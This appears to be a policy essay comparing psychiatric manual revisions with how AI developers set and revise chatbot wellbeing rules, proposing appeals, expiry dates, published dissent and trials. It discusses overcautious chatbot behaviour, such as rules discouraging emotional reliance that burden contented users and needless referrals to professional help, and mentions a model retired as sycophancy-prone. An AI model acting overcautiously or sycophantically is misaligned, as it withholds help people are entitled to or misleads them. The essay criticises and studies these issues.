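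In an earlier article, *Do we understand the real-world consequences of a future DSM?*, Veldmeijer and van Os (2026) warned that a diagnosis can work as an "identity intervention", changing how people see themselves. Veldmeijer wrote partly from his own experience as a patient. Oquendo and colleagues share some of this concern. They hope that recording symptoms that cut across disorders, and teaching people what the categories are, will stop anyone from taking the categories too literally. Earlier editions already carried warnings against this, but Hyman doubted that the warnings had much effect.

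### Patients as advisers or as members

Alpert said on the podcast that "nothing about us without us" was an important principle for the committee. The committee has talked to people with psychiatric conditions and plans to hold focus groups with them and their carers, then analyse the answers statistically. For example, it wants to know whether its quality-of-life measures mean anything to the people who will fill them in.

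Veldmeijer and colleagues call this role consultative because experts will still design the manual and decide what counts as evidence. *Revising the DSM-VI*, an opinion article by people with lived experience from eight countries, including India, Peru and Zimbabwe, warns that the revision may strengthen a biomedical view that neglects social and political causes of distress. Their governments can vote on the ICD but not on the DSM, even though the DSM influences care in all those countries.

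Focus groups are good for improving a questionnaire but less suited to showing that the committee has asked the wrong question, because the organisers usually choose the topics. Silverstein was useful to the nomenclature committee in 1973 because he challenged the inclusion of homosexuality in the manual. The committee would not have learned much from asking gay patients to help reword the criteria.

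*Why Should People with Lived Experience Be Included in the DSM Revision Process?* makes two more concrete proposals. The APA would create a committee made up entirely of people with lived experience to review public comments and keep in touch with patients' organisations. Each committee that reviews criteria would also have at least two members who have had the condition. These members would see the evidence and could object before the decision was final.

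Choosing those members would be difficult. Oquendo wants to hear from carers partly because they may see things differently from patients, and a widow and her children may well disagree about whether she is ill. People with the same diagnosis disagree too. If the autism group had reserved two seats in 2012, they might have gone to Ari Ne'eman, who wanted a single diagnosis, and Michael John Carley, who organised a petition against the new criteria. Their votes would have cancelled out, but if the APA had published their reasons, a later committee could have checked which of them was right about who would lose services.

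## Revision procedures for AI wellbeing standards

OpenAI revised its Model Spec at least five times between February 2025 and August 2026, whereas nineteen years passed between DSM-IV and DSM-5. But a company can revise often without listening to anybody. Someone who thinks a standard is harming people must be able to find out what it is, present evidence against it and get an answer. AI developers already publish specifications and sometimes ask the public about them. Courts and legislatures commonly use appeals, expiry dates and published dissents, but there is little sign that any developer has applied these to its chatbot's standards for user wellbeing.

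### Published specifications and unpublished guides

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company writes the rules for its models. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and people from many departments, including research, safety and legal, approve the final text. The rules usually describe behaviour OpenAI wants now or within about three months, so the current model may not follow all of them. Users can change some rules, called defaults, such as those on tone, but not the hard rules, which mostly guard against physical harm, crime and catastrophe.

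OpenAI has also published an archive of every version since February 2025, so a critic can look up when a rule appeared and what it replaced. ICD officials, by contrast, destroyed many of their negotiating records.

The archive is less useful for wellbeing because the details are elsewhere. OpenAI notes that the Spec does not cover "every internal policy distinction", and it has not published the full taxonomies that separate healthy use of ChatGPT from emotional reliance. A reader can learn that OpenAI discourages reliance but not exactly what counts as reliance. In the 1980s, critics of self-defeating personality disorder got some of its criteria rewritten by showing which ones fitted a battered wife, which they could not have done if they had known only the disorder's name.

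Anthropic's equivalent is a single long document, *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say they expect some of their thinking to look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect". They generally prefer to teach Claude good judgement instead of fixed rules, partly because training on a narrow rule can teach a model more than they intend. For example, if they trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this did the person no good, Claude might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the people it talks to.

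Outsiders will find judgement harder to challenge than a rule. Askell and colleagues concede that relying on judgement makes an AI somewhat less predictable and transparent, and somewhat harder to evaluate. A critic of the Model Spec can quote a rule and demand a new one, but a woman who thinks Claude has misjudged her solitude may have no rule to cite. Written rules, however, will be wrong for some people their writers didn't foresee. A sensible standard would set precise rules for serious actions, such as contacting a relative, and leave more of the conversation to judgement.

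Anthropic's constitution takes precedence over any other guideline that conflicts with it. A similar rule would have been useful to the APA in 1973, when its trustees removed homosexuality from the DSM but left a definition of sexual deviation on the same page that still included it. Under such a rule, that definition would have lost its authority at once, at least on paper.

### Asking the public

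Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked about 1,000 Americans which principles a chatbot should follow. Participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers then trained a model on the resulting constitution. The model showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did its tasks equally well, so members of the public can produce principles that work in training. But the bias tests did not measure whether the model gave better advice to a lonely or grieving person.

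OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant read between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible replies to each and explained the ranking. A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. If that figure is the share of pairs of replies placed in the same order, random ranking would match half the time, and agreement corrected for chance would be about 0.6.

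The figure may also make the Spec look better than it is. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model read the document. The model may have been partly predicting what people like instead of applying the rules.

OpenAI looked for possible changes in two ways. A model searched the disagreements, drafted new wording and tested whether it improved agreement with the participants. Separately, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. Only the researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to pick up indirect hints of suicidal intent. Staff then reviewed the proposals, but nobody asked the participants whether the final wording was what they had meant.

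The changes were modest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified its rule on political content for broad audiences, declined to allow political content tailored to particular groups, and put off a decision on erotica for adults. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not simply following the survey. Participants compared replies to one request at a time, so they had no reason to consider what would happen if a million people asked for tailored propaganda.

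OpenAI also limited what participants could object to by choosing the requests, which it based on principles from the February 2025 Model Spec such as "Be empathetic" and "Avoid overstepping". The Model Spec had no section on users' relationships until October 2025, two months after OpenAI published the survey. OpenAI made that section a "root" rule, which nobody can override in any conversation. It had said in the survey report that it was less likely to adopt public proposals the higher a rule stood, so it put a contested norm about company and solitude at the level where the public has the least influence.

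A representative survey would not have solved the APA's problem either. In 1970, a random sample of 1,000 Americans would have included few openly gay people, and most of the others would probably have supported classifying homosexuality as a disorder. The APA needed to hear from the minority it was diagnosing and from researchers who had studied that minority outside the clinic. A survey can show a developer whether a rule offends most people, but the developer also has to seek out the people it is used to judge.

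### A right to appeal

A user can give a chatbot's reply a thumbs down, but nobody has to answer. An appeal would let a user see that the system had flagged his conversations for emotional reliance and explain why the flag was wrong. Someone with the authority to remove the flag would have to reply with reasons. The developer would also count successful appeals against each rule and would have to review any rule with a large number of them. Without that review, a company could keep removing mistaken flags from people who are content to be alone without ever examining why it misjudged them.

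European law has something close to this for more serious decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, lets people contest certain decisions, such as the refusal of a loan, that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. This right would almost certainly not cover advice to see more of one's friends.

Reviewing appeals need not be prohibitively expensive. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 1.2 million of 800 million people. If one in a thousand of them appealed each week and each case took fifteen minutes, the reviews would take 300 hours a week, or about eight full-time staff. If one in a hundred appealed, the reviews would take about eighty staff.

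Reviewers could still treat the complaint as another symptom. To reduce this risk, a developer could follow the example of Evelyn Hooker's blind ratings by hiding the flag from reviewers and mixing flagged users' complaints with similar ones from other people. If reviewers rejected the flagged complaints more often once they could see the flag, the developer would know that it was influencing them. Blinding would not help against a company or government that wanted the wrong answer, so some appeals should go to an outside body, which Soviet dissidents did not have at home.

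### Expiry dates and recorded dissent

Under the Texas Sunset Act of 1977, most state agencies close on a fixed date, usually after twelve years, unless the legislature votes to keep them. A developer could similarly give each contested rule an expiry date. Before that date, the rule's supporters would have to show that it was still doing some good, whereas in DSM revisions the burden of proof usually falls on those who want a change.

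Psychiatry's history gives some reason to think that deadlines work. Scheduled revisions removed Rett syndrome from the DSM and the almost unused sexual orientation categories from the ICD, whereas the first 29 proposals the APA received from outside led to no removals. An expiry date would also have forced the editors of DSM-II to revisit the inconsistent definition they had left in place.

OpenAI already removes rules that have become unnecessary. It once advised its models to show their working before answering hard calculations, but it says newer models learn to do this in training. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in August 2026 it removed guidance written for models that did not reason before answering. Engineers can easily tell when a technical instruction is no longer useful, but they have no such signal for a rule about solitude, which makes that rule a better candidate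 for a fixed date.

Renewal could become a formality, as it does with many committees that reapprove the same thing every year. One safeguard is to write down at the start which findings would end the rule. Großmann similarly argues that people should judge an AI system against a target fixed in advance, rather than reconstruct what they wanted after seeing the result. The developer must also decide what happens if nobody acts by the deadline. For a rule on suicide, the previous version should return, because having no rule would be dangerous.

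Appeal courts publish the opinions of judges who lost the vote, and later courts sometimes adopt them. The nomenclature committee that considered homosexuality was "completely divided" in 1973, but historians know this only because a letter from its chairman survived. OpenAI reports that staff can often reach consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely, but its published rules do not include the losing side's views when staff cannot agree. Askell and colleagues thank sixteen outside commenters on the constitution, including a bishop and a priest, without recording what any of them objected to.

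Dissenters' reasons matter more than their number. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a ranking of preferences records what people chose but not why. Two people might both put the same reply last, one because it was cold and the other because it was intrusive. A developer who saw only the ranking could make the reply warmer but also more intrusive. In January 2026, OpenAI released the criteria its survey participants used to judge replies, which lets outsiders examine some of their reasons. It could do the same for the clinicians who grade ChatGPT, who disagree about a quarter of the time.

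### Audits and norms that outlast their rules

An outside auditor can ask whether a model follows its specification or whether the specification is right. *SpecEval* (2025) tests the first by having one model respond to requests and another judge whether the responses fit the developer's published specification. In March 2026, OpenAI released its own such tests, which cover as much of the Model Spec as possible with a small number of examples. Like benchmarks based on the diagnostic manuals, these tests cannot show whether the rules are right.

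The second question requires evidence about users. An auditor would need to see the taxonomy, know how often the detector makes mistakes with different groups, and follow people after they receive the advice. The auditor would also need a fixed copy of each model, which researchers no longer have for the later version of GPT-4o. A developer that pays for an audit should not be able to stop the auditor from publishing it. Otherwise outsiders would have to rely on the developer's word, as they had to rely on the APA's assurance about industry ties.

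Deleting a rule from the document is only the first step in removing it. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models don't fully match the Spec. Training may lag behind the text, may accidentally teach something inconsistent with it, and cannot cover every situation. The Spec also describes only the model, while the product includes memory and monitoring. An old norm about reliance could therefore survive in a detector, an automated grader or a stored note about a user. Askell and colleagues also worry that narrow rules can teach a model broader habits. If a rule taught the model to protect itself from blame, deleting the rule would not remove that habit.

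The best way to check whether a model still follows a retired rule is to reuse the rule's original test. Developers could keep the conversations in which the rule required a particular response and count that response as a mistake. They should add versions in other words and other languages, and some in which the subject comes up only in passing, because a model may stop using a phrase while its responses still reflect the old attitude. A search for the old word can miss this, as the DSM shows: distress about sexual orientation stayed in the manual for 26 years after the word "homosexuality" was removed.

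If the old advice does not appear in 1,000 test conversations, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its true rate is below about 0.3 per cent. If 1.2 million people each had one such conversation, up to about 3,600 of them could still receive the old advice. Testers would need 10,000 conversations without the old advice to lower that limit to about 360.

### Replies that leave room for disagreement

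A chatbot can give an accurate and useful answer without deciding a contested question. If a widow asks eight months after her husband's death whether her grief is normal, it could tell her that the ICD allows a diagnosis after six months and the DSM after twelve, and that committees chose these thresholds partly by judgement. It could add that she may seek help now, whichever manual is right. A gay man who consulted DSM-II, by contrast, would have read that he had a disorder, but not that Hooker had published contrary evidence eleven years earlier.

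Users could also set some of the norms. OpenAI suggests that it might one day offer several sets of defaults based on different values. A man who lives alone by choice might tell a chatbot not to comment on how much he uses it unless he asks. But a user's choice isn't always good evidence of what is good for them. Spizzirri describes a future assistant that builds such rapport with people that they agree to things they would otherwise have refused. Someone in that position might turn off every warning. A developer could reduce the risk by delaying the setting by a few days, asking the user about it again some months later, and never letting it switch off the response to a suicide plan.

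Offering several views works only while the chatbot is talking. Spizzirri notes that a system can represent many conflicting values side by side but has to choose one course when it acts. A chatbot can describe three views of solitude to a man, but it must either message his sister or leave her alone. It should therefore need stronger grounds to act than to comment, and a simple calculation shows how much stronger. Let *p* be the chance that something is wrong, *B* the good an intervention does if so, and *C* the harm it does if not. Intervening is worthwhile on average when

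p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a gentle question does nine times as much good when something is wrong as harm when nothing is. Asking is then justified if the probability that something is wrong is above 10 per cent. If contacting a relative about a man's solitude does three times as much harm when nothing is wrong as good when something is, the probability must be above 75 per cent.

Doubt about the norm lowers *p*, the chance that something is wrong, even when the detector works well. To use invented numbers, if there is a 90 per cent chance that the man relies almost entirely on a chatbot, and only 40 per cent of people who do so are worse off by their own standards, then *p* is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36 per cent. That is high enough to justify asking him the question but not contacting his sister. Any developer who sends alerts has made a similar estimate, if only by choosing where to set the detector.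 For a suicide plan, there is little doubt about the norm and an alert may save a life, so the *p* required for an alert should be far lower.

### What the law forbids

Lawmakers can also ban some automated judgements altogether, as Illinois did in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Under the act, nobody may offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work, but not to make therapeutic decisions, communicate with clients as a therapist would, or detect clients' emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if a professional reviews and approves it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

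Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, but not from written text alone. An employer therefore may not use a camera to judge which staff look depressed.

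Both laws cover settings where a judgement could do particular harm. An employee cannot easily refuse her employer's camera, and a patient has reason to trust something sold as therapy. A ban also stops a bad standard from spreading before anyone has tested it. But neither law does much about a general chatbot that tells an adult at home to see more people. Illinois exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, and the European ban does not apply to homes.

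A law can also make a contested norm hard to change. The Illinois act is based on the view that therapy should come from a person. Many people would agree, but someone who cannot find or afford a therapist might not. If trials showed that a supervised chatbot helped such people, the legislature would have to amend the act, and Edelman and colleagues warn that regulation often takes years or decades to catch up with technology. Legislators could therefore give such bans a review date too.

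### Emotional reliance, from first draft to retraining

OpenAI first noticed signs of attachment to its model while testing GPT-4o's voice in 2024, when one user told it, "This is our last day together." AllSides (2024) reports that OpenAI then named "emotional reliance" as a risk, partly because a model that remembers details about people is both more appealing and easier to depend on. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a later OpenAI essay, promised that more testing, social science research and conversations with users would inform the Model Spec.

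Some critics thought this was too slow. TechRadar's *OpenAI's high-minded approach to AI-human relationships ignores reality* said systems should already detect dependency, so that ChatGPT could suggest a break to someone who spent hours a day talking to it like a partner. Others complained that OpenAI was too cautious. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged on 14 October 2025 that its caution about mental health had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems", in a post quoted by HODL FM's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT's mental health safeguards*.

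Thirteen days later OpenAI added the root rule "Respect real-world ties". OpenAI says the rule discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, with examples about closeness, relationship advice and loneliness. The company estimated that the October 2025 model update had reduced undesired replies about reliance by about 80 per cent in ordinary use. Like OpenAI's other scores, this figure measures only how well replies fit the company's own taxonomy. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified what kinds of relationship with a chatbot are appropriate for teenagers.

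Under the procedures described above, the rule could develop differently. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a strict draft that would have Claude be "especially careful" not to let users become emotionally attached to or dependent on it. A reader objected that this would be worst for people with no other relationships. Suppose a developer starts with a draft like this and publishes it with its definition of dependence. Housebound and autistic users reply that the chatbot is the easiest company they have, and some clinicians answer that people often fail to notice their lives shrinking. Both claims are plausible, and a trial could test them.

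The developer recruits adults who use the chatbot for companionship and agree to take part, leaving out anyone who shows signs of suicidal thinking or psychosis. Half get the strict rule. For the other half, the chatbot raises the subject only if the user asks or describes some harm. Each person writes down before the trial what would count as things going wrong, such as losing touch with a sister or missing work, because the chatbot may change their idea of a good life during the trial. Three months later, researchers check whether any of these things have happened.

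Askell and colleagues would accept reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", but what a person endorses may change over time. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a person whose values change should give weight to their past, present and expected future values. Researchers could approximate this by asking participants again at the end of the trial and a year later. If most participants who had been content later regretted the habit, the clinicians would have a much stronger case.

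If things went wrong for 10 per cent of one group and 12 per cent of the other, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible for a company with over a million such users. But if 5 per cent of participants were housebound, each group would include only 190 housebound people, and the trial could reliably detect a difference in harm among them only if the rate roughly doubled, from 10 to 20 per cent. Since the objection came mainly from small minorities like this one, the developer should recruit extra participants from them.

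Before seeing the results, the developer also commits itself to dropping the strict rule unless it reduces harm by at least two percentage points. Suppose it helps people who had said they wanted more company but does nothing for those who were content. The revised rule might look like this:

| What the user shows | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Prefers the chatbot to people, with no sign of harm | Answers normally and doesn't raise the subject |
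| Feels lonely or wants to see more people | Talks about it and offers practical suggestions |
| Has stopped eating properly, working or paying rent | Names the problem plainly and suggests specific help |
| Describes a plan for suicide | Follows the separate rules for emergencies |

The developer then updates the taxonomy, the detector and the automated graders along with the specification, and retrains the model. If it left the graders unchanged, they would mark the new behaviour as a failure and training would gradually restore the old rule. It also reruns the old test conversations with the scoring reversed. For a while it reports scores under both versions, because OpenAI warns that measurements may not be comparable once its methods change. It also publishes the dissent of a clinician who thinks that waiting for missed rent is too long to wait, and sets an expiry date one year away.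 If the one-year follow-up supports the clinician, the next reviewers will already have the argument.

### Capture, emergencies and people who need a clear answer

Organised groups could take over a consultation. A company that sells companion chatbots could fund a users' association that praises attachment, and a single campaign can send thousands of identical comments. Vague wording makes this easier. Edelman and colleagues warn that political slogans can take over values written as plain text, and almost anyone could endorse "healthy connection" while meaning something different by it.

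Random selection gives some protection against organized campaigns, because they cannot choose who is invited. The people a rule affects could then submit evidence and arguments, provided they disclose who funds them, but the size of their group would not decide the outcome. Großmann objects that appealing to fair process only replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining fairness. He is right that choosing a procedure is also a value judgement, but people who will never agree about the value of solitude may still agree that a recluse should have a say before others judge how he lives.

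Closed procedures can be captured too. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, the model was at the centre of several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions (Silberling, 2026, *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*). A company being sued for protecting users too little has a financial reason to prefer strict rules, and few contented users will sue because the rules are too strict.

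Openness poses more serious risks in emergencies. If a developer published exactly which phrases trigger an alert, a person planning suicide could avoid them. Consultation could also delay urgent protections. Developers can publish the norm and the error rates while showing the detection methods only to auditors, though the public then has to trust the auditors. They can also introduce an emergency rule immediately and let it expire after perhaps ninety days unless a review confirms it. This would have let OpenAI act quickly on suicide in 2025 without making every rule it adopted at the same time permanent.

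Presenting several views could fail people who need a definite answer. If a man believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, a chatbot should not offer him a range of opinions on whether they are. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A chatbot that disagrees clearly can evidently do some good. Presenting several views makes sense when informed people disagree about values, but not when one side is wrong about the facts.

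Even where the norm is disputed, the chatbot can recommend one next step, because a frightened or exhausted person may not be able to weigh three positions. If the widow says she can't bear another month like the last, it should tell her to call her doctor and help her work out what to say. It can explain the disagreement between the manuals later, if she wants to know.
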